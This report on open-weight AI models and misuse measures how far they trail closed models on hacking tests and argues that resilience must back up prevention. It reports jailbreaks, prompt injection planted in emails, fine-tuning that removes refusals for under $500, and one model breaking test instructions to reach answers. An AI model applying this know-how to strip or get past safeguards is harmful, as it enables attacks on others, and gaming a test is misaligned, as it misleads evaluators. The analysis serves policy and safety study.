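# Open-Weight AI Models near the Frontier and the Limits of Preventing Misuse

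## What open weights are, and the argument from them to resilience

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using a vast body of text until the outputs become useful. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who has them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

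People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed, so users can exchange text with it but cannot access its weights. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the weights of strong models, as Meta and OpenAI have done in the United States. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised people around the world with a capable open-weight model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) recounts that observers have since then expected the Chinese government to stop such releases. The government has not done so. Anyone with enough computing power can use these models for any purpose, including cyberattacks, and their developers cannot take them back. Many researchers conclude that keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it can work only for a while,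 and that societies should prepare for when it no longer does.

### Open-weight, open-source and hosted

Several forms of release lie between secrecy and full publication. Bengio and colleagues sort them by what an outsider receives. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) puts the end of the developer's control at the point where the weights become public. In the table, an API is an interface that lets other software send requests to a model, and fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples.

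| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Filter requests, watch for abuse, ban users, withdraw the model |
| API access | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 | The same |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 | The same |
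| Open-weight | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Publish advice or a newer version |
| Weights, data and code | Also inspect how the developer trained it | BLOOM | Publish advice or a newer version |

Journalists and companies often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks AI developers to describe their training data in comparable detail. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes such a description. Someone who downloads one of these models can use and change it but cannot reproduce it or check what data it was trained on.

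For misuse, whether a person can get the model file matters more than what its licence allows. Meta's Llama licence forbids military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese military researchers used the models anyway.

Companies host open-weight models as well as closed ones. Many people who use DeepSeek's models have never downloaded one; they use an app or rent access from a firm that runs the model for them. That firm can filter requests and close accounts, but a user who dislikes the filters can switch to another host or a private machine, which isn't possible with a closed model.

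### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

- Broader access: nearly anyone can obtain the weights. Developers sometimes limit a release to approved users, but such limits are hard to enforce. Skill and the price of hardware still narrow the circle of people who can run the largest models.
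- Greater customisation: users can fine-tune the model, compress it to fit a smaller machine, or cut parts out of it. They can also train away its habit of refusing harmful requests.
- Local running: the model works on the user's own computers, and no data needs to leave the building.
- No recall: a developer can ask websites to take the file down, but copies already made stay where they are, and their owners can share them.
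- No monitoring: the developer does not see what people ask the model to do. A company that specialises in hosting models might cooperate in watching for abuse. A private machine offers no such opening.

A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. That would not have worked if the fault had been in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

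Closed models' safeguards can also fail. Users trick these models into giving harmful answers, and fine-tuning through an API can weaken the safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can notice this and respond.

### What openness is good for

Open weights most clearly benefit research. Scientists who study how a model arrives at its answers need to see the numbers inside it, which an API does not show. They also need the same model to be available next year, and closed developers regularly retire theirs. Some studies need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a team that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. But researchers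 who want to trace a bias to its origin also need the training data, which few developers publish.

Hospitals and banks value open weights for privacy, because they can run a model on their own premises and never send a patient's file or a client's accounts to another company. A local model also works where there is no internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone.

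Open weights also help competition, because a small firm that starts from them skips the largest expense in the business, training the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing at early 2024 prices, and frontier models now cost far more. A start-up can adapt a published model to legal drafting, or to a language that no large company considers worth supporting, and can decide what the model should refuse to discuss. Open weights do less to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, where a few companies make the chips. Developers of open models also see less of how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve.

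Commercial interests influence both sides of the debate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. Still, the two sides agree on some points. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that the company had never sought a ban. An industry letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. The signatories add that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. The two sides still disagree about how much harm follows from releasing weights and what anyone can do about it.

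### Prevention, resilience and deterrence

Prevention means reducing harm by keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell fireworks to children practises prevention. With AI, prevention includes refusal training, filters, account bans and withholding weights.

Resilience is a society's capacity to block, withstand and recover from harmful use that nobody prevented. Smoke alarms and fire doors, for example, limit the damage from a fire no matter who started it. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. A second login step helps an organisation resist a cyberattack. Dividing its network into sealed sections keeps the rest running while one part is down, offline backups let it rebuild without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident helps others fix the same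 weakness.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Bengio and colleagues class this screening as resilience, as does *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Screening resembles prevention in that it denies an attacker something, but classing it as resilience makes sense here because the attacker already has whatever help the AI model can give, and the screening blocks the next step.

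Deterrence is separate from both. It makes people less willing to do harm but leaves them able to, as the prison sentence for arson does. It depends on a credible threat of catching the culprit. Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot trace misuse back to its source, though the police have other ways to find the culprit. A terrorist who expects to die is hard to deter, whatever the means of tracing the attack.

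### The argument in five premises

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of the case for resilience. It argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and obstructs good uses along with bad ones. It proposed adaptation as a complement to such controls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so a policy that keeps that ability out of reach today has to cover more people and cheaper machines every year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the wide spread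 of open-weight models as inevitable and resilience to their risks as critical.

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear in open-weight models a few months after closed models first reach them.
2. Safeguards do not bind someone who holds the weights, and nobody can undo a release.
3. People who intend harm obtain these models and use them.
4. The models add to what such people could already do.
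5. No available restriction will reliably stop every such release.

Therefore prevention delays misuse, and protection after the delay rests on resilience.

Premise 1 can be tested by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, a running overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on general ability. The premise would be false if the lag grew to several years, or if open-weight models kept pace in general ability but stayed far behind in the skills that matter for attacks. Such measurements usually cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers also hold stronger models in private, so the true lag is longer than the measured one.

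Premise 2 makes two claims. The first, that nobody can recall the copies, follows from what downloading is. The second, about whether safeguards hold, is empirical and depends mostly on the resources needed to remove them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can at most hope to make removal burdensome. If removing a safeguard took as many resources as training the dangerous ability, the premise would be false for practical purposes.

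Premise 3, that malicious people use these models, is also empirical, but it is hard to test because private use leaves no record with the developer. If investigators of real attacks kept finding closed models, or no AI at all, that would count against the premise. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. The warning is fair, but if it were the whole answer, no observation could ever count against the premise. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues from the side of open-model advocates that people who warned that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure made a prediction that can now be tested. Lambert expected the prediction to fail, though by late October 2026 he admitted to being nervous.

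Premise 4 concerns what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. The premise is false wherever the same people would do equally well without the new model, for instance because the information is on Wikipedia. It can be true for one kind of harm and false for another, so hacking, biological weapons and faked sexual images each need their own version of the argument.

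Premise 5 is a forecast about governments and companies, and it depends heavily on the word "every", since a single release is enough to put a capability into circulation. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Model weights have no equivalent bottleneck once they are public. Whether governments and companies can prevent publication is less clear, because few companies can train a model near the frontier, and Webster judges that China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Governments could prove the premise wrong by agreeing to withhold dangerous weights and maintaining that control for years, despite theft, falling costs and the possibility of deliberate release.

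The argument for resilience weakens in different ways depending on which premise is false. If safeguards held or restrictions worked, prevention would be enough and resilience would be a backup. If malicious people ignored open-weight models or gained nothing from them, there would be less extra harm to withstand. If open-weight models lagged the frontier by ten years, the argument would still hold but lose most of its urgency.

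The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that resilience will be enough. Toner, who favours modest efforts to lengthen the delay, concedes that AI may advance too fast for defences to keep up. Both prevention and resilience could fail in the case Amodei describes, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy.

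## How far downloadable models trail the frontier

The first premise of the argument is that open-weight models reach dangerous capabilities a few months after closed models do. British and American government institutes and several private groups have measured this delay, and most of their estimates for 2026 are between four and seven months. The estimates depend heavily on which test is used, though, and the newest closed models have done things that no open-weight model has yet done.

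### Months and points

Lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Written as a formula, for any level c:

lag(c) = date an open-weight model first reached c − date a closed model first reached c

People often quote the score gap instead, which is the difference in points between the best open-weight model and the best closed one on a single day. Converting that gap into time requires knowing how fast closed models are improving.

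How far GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier depends on the kind of work. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. On a set of short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 204 days, or 6.7 months.

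Score gaps can be converted into months in the same way. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4, or 7.8 points higher. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi K2.6's score in November 2025, with 153.5, so by that comparison Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

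That result is fragile. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small error in a score can cause an open model to be matched with an earlier closed one. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and the estimated lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, allows for that.

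### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the analysis for the group in May, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and found what they describe as a slightly larger gap of four months, or 8 points. The extra month is weak evidence of a trend because a point or two can change the estimated lag considerably.

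The two studies also show why a gap in points is a poor measure of a gap in time. Epoch compared the 7-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart, and the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a longer lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, so it can compare models that took somewhat different tests. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which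 would raise an even chance to 91%.

Open-weight models can trail further on particular skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on its test of whether models can work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

The lag also depends on what hardware someone can afford. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. A hobbyist limited to these models therefore faces a longer lag than a criminal group or government that can rent servers to run larger ones.

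### Hacking ability

For misuse, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

In one, the models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, taking finished software apart to see how it works, or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorts the tasks by the expertise they require: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and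 writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about where Opus 4.5 did. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

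AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model trailed by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network, which gives the two ends of the range. V4-Pro trailed by even more on the network.

AISI places less weight on the network result because it rests on fewer tests. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one is easier than breaking into a well-run company. Refusals barely affected the results, but AISI's researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and think they slightly underestimated them as a result.

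The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. Still, V4-Pro solved those short tasks at about a forty-fifth of the price of a frontier model released five months earlier. An attacker on a fixed budget could make dozens of attempts for what one used to cost.

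The next model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete runs, of 10 | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
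| ExploitBench: tasks ending in code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into a means of attack. The model receives a version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for a known flaw in it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Results range from a crash, the weakest, to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any command on the target. Kimi K3 often made partial progress but never reached code execution. It scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

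The length of this lag depends on how success is defined. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a result AISI reported in April 2026. Kimi K3 was about three months behind if a single complete run is enough, but it had not caught up if the model has to succeed more often than not. An attacker who can make repeated attempts may not need a reliable model. With a success rate of one in ten, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, provided the failures don't alert anybody.

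The two institutes called their results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the general picture with separate testing by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks and ran its own copy of the model. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular saw do so. On the company's hardest test, open-ended research into flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

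Estimates of how far Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, trails the frontier vary widely. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own figures put the model ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding software flaws. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 for Anthropic with Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months before their article. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,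 Barry used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests and found in October that GLM-5.3 performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. These findings can all be true, because a model can acquire the same kind of skill as an older one and still use it successfully less often.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), the newest result, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June 2026, so the lag was about four months to Kimi's launch and five to the release of its weights. AISI judges that the gap has broadly held since July.

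This result matters because a lasting lead for closed models would have counted heavily against the premise. In the spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and in July the institute said its data could not predict whether open-weight models would follow. Within months, an open-weight model had matched a closed one released after those jumps.

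All of this evidence concerns general ability or hacking. AISI warns against applying its results to other skills, and none of these tests measures, for example, how far open-weight models trail in helping someone make a biological weapon. For that harm, the premise is inferred from general ability.

### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

Researchers can calculate the lag for a given level of capability only once an open-weight model has reached that level. Until then, they know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since a closed model first reached it.

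The clearest current case is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. Unlike The Last Ones, this simulated network has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, there were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the test was somewhat easier than it should have been.

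Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. The final lag for open-weight models on this range is not yet known. Counting from 1 December, it was at least one week when AISI published the Kimi result on 8 December, and it will be at least six months if no open-weight model has solved the range by 1 June 2027. Both figures would be slightly higher if counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra.

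The estimated average lag of four to seven months includes only leads that open-weight models have already closed, so the longest-lasting leads are left out for longest. The figure is reliable for judging how old a closed model today's best open-weight model resembles. Using it to forecast when open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra means assuming that the next catch-up will take about as long as the previous ones.

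### Why the estimates differ

| Published | Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of several | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Average of several | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
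| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | 4 to 5 months |

Part of the spread comes from whether the test questions are public. Questions and answers posted online can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train a model on similar problems to raise its score. A private test makes both harder. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, that model and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

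Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference, since several models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap to show. Still, public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

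Results also vary with elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform at its best. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. If testers know a closed model better than an open-weight one, they may unintentionally overstate the lag.

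A token limit sets how long a model can keep trying, so a low limit hides the difference between a model that was stuck and one that would have kept making progress. To check for this, AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, which makes the four-month figure more trustworthy. AISI capped its network attacks at 100 million tokens, though, and a patient attacker could use more.

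When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026, the model reached some correct answers by breaking the instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A tester who checks only the answers would credit the model with skill it had not shown, although an attacker wouldn't mind how it got into a system.

The lag also depends on the starting date, because developers have their models in private before outsiders can test them. If a company finishes training a model in January, lets outsiders try it in April and sees an open-weight model match it in August, the published lag is four months but the true lag is seven. Limited releases make the starting date even less clear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, so testers could measure it while most people could not use it. The later starting date is the useful one for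 defenders, because they can't prepare with a model they can't access.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Open-weight developers catch up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A weaker model can learn from a stronger model's worked answers how to solve problems that its developer would otherwise have to teach it by slower, more expensive methods. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had linked more than 23 million exchanges with its models to distillation by Moonshot AI, and 3.4 million to distillation by Z.ai, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Moonshot disputes that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own design changes.

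The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would give Kimi K3 few examples of that skill to learn from. If this is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open-weight ones. The idea fits Kimi K3, but other results count against it as a general rule. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, the reverse of the expected pattern. GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits soon after Kimi K3 had failed to, so developers evidently have other ways to teach the skill.

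Distillation is becoming harder. OpenAI reported in November that attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. A source told Reuters that such protections are partly why Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next large model (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). As long as one strong closed model remains easy to distill, the others' protections will have a limited effect.

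Computing power is the other constraint. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres abroad, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that such chips were decisive for Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts large rentals of such chips. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

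The average lag grows when open-weight releases are further apart, even if each new model catches up as far as the last one did. Suppose that an open-weight model is four months behind the best closed model on the day it comes out and that closed models improve steadily. If the next open-weight release comes six months later, the lag will have grown to ten months, with an average of seven over the period. If it comes a year later, the lag will have grown to sixteen months, with an average of ten.

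That calculation considers only Moonshot, and it holds only if other developers slow down too. Some may need fewer chips than before. On 23 November, with GLM-5.5 late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, or individual weights. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to try Chinese-made chips. Even if the restrictions doubled the lag, it would be roughly a year, far short of the several years that would make the first premise false.

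## Why safeguards do not survive the release of weights

Most of the safeguards on a closed model are filters, monitoring systems and staff at the company that runs it, which are separate from the model and are not released with its weights. Developers also build some safeguards into the weights, chiefly by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but people can usually train these away for a tiny fraction of what the model cost. The best hope for a lasting safeguard is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Researchers have had some success with this in biology, using small models, but it is hard to see how it could work for hacking.

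### Which safeguards come with a download

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it operates | Once a stranger holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material from the training text | Before training | Remains, but the holder can supply the missing material |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Suppresses knowledge the model already has, or makes it harder to restore | In the weights | Remains until further training undoes it |
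| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | In the weights | Remains until further training undoes it |
| Input and output filters | Screen requests and answers with a separate program | On the host's servers | Gone, unless the holder chooses to run one |
| Monitoring | Looks for signs of abuse across many conversations | On the host's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks | Limit risky abilities to approved people | At sign-up | Gone, since anyone can pass on a copy |
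| Account bans | Cut off a user who misuses the model | On the host's servers | Gone, since there is no account |
| Repairs | Fix a weakness that someone finds after release | In a new version | Reach only people who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model offline | On the host's servers | Gone for every copy already made |

AISI points out that filters, monitoring and bans all depend on control over access to the model. If someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a hospital's network, a filter may block the request, or the model may refuse. If the model helps, monitoring may detect the pattern over the following days, and the company can then close the account and fix the weakness in its safeguards. On a private copy of an open-weight model, only the refusal remains, and the attacker can take as long as needed to remove it without anyone noticing.

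People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may still encounter filters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A business can use a filter like this to stop its chatbot from producing abuse, but an attacker with a private copy of a model won't install one.

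Built-in safeguards last when they serve the person running the model. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was handling for a user, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. The person running the model has good reason to keep that protection, but a malicious one also has good reason to remove refusals, which protect other people from misuse.

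### How much open-weight models refuse

Some open-weight models refuse so few requests that an attacker has hardly any safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking.

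CAISI got more mixed results for the same model. It wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, with up to 300 messages for each, the model never refused.

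GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react to a stated bad purpose more than to the task itself. That probably explains why SaferAI saw no refusals, if its tasks, like most tests of hacking skill, didn't state a criminal purpose. Refusals that depend on users admitting bad intentions will stop some careless or impulsive people but few serious criminals. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested, but much more often than American ones.

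When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses on its hosted service. It tested the American models with their developers' filters on. The comparison fairly shows what someone intent on misuse would face with each model, but not how much of the difference comes from refusal training and how much from the filters.

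Later releases have not been much stricter. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking "without pushback" (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). Earlier in the year, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's requests, mostly to reverse-engineer software, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

In August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

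GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak. In September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Given Anthropic's commercial interest, it would help if someone without a stake in the comparison repeated it. The finding about GLM-5.3 is consistent with what SaferAI and CAISI saw in the model before it.

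### What it costs to remove refusals

An evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 suggests that training an open-weight model to refuse much more firmly would not help for long. The evaluators came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and several other institutions. One of them spent about ten hours and less than $500 on computing, and cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%. The altered model kept its main abilities and gave detailed help with weapons. These figures come from *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written newsletter that summarises the evaluation, so they deserve some caution.

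At $500, removing the refusals from a model that cost $100 million to develop would cost 1/200,000 as much as developing it, far below the level at which premise 2 would fail. The cost would still be small if the true figure were many times higher.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes little in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a "wrapper" on top. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives retains the relevant chemical knowledge, and a little more training can make it answer them again. Users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless material for their own business.

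The safeguards also need to be removed only once per model. Whoever alters the weights can post them online, and everyone else can then download a version that no longer refuses, without needing the skill or the $500.

### Attempts to build safeguards that last

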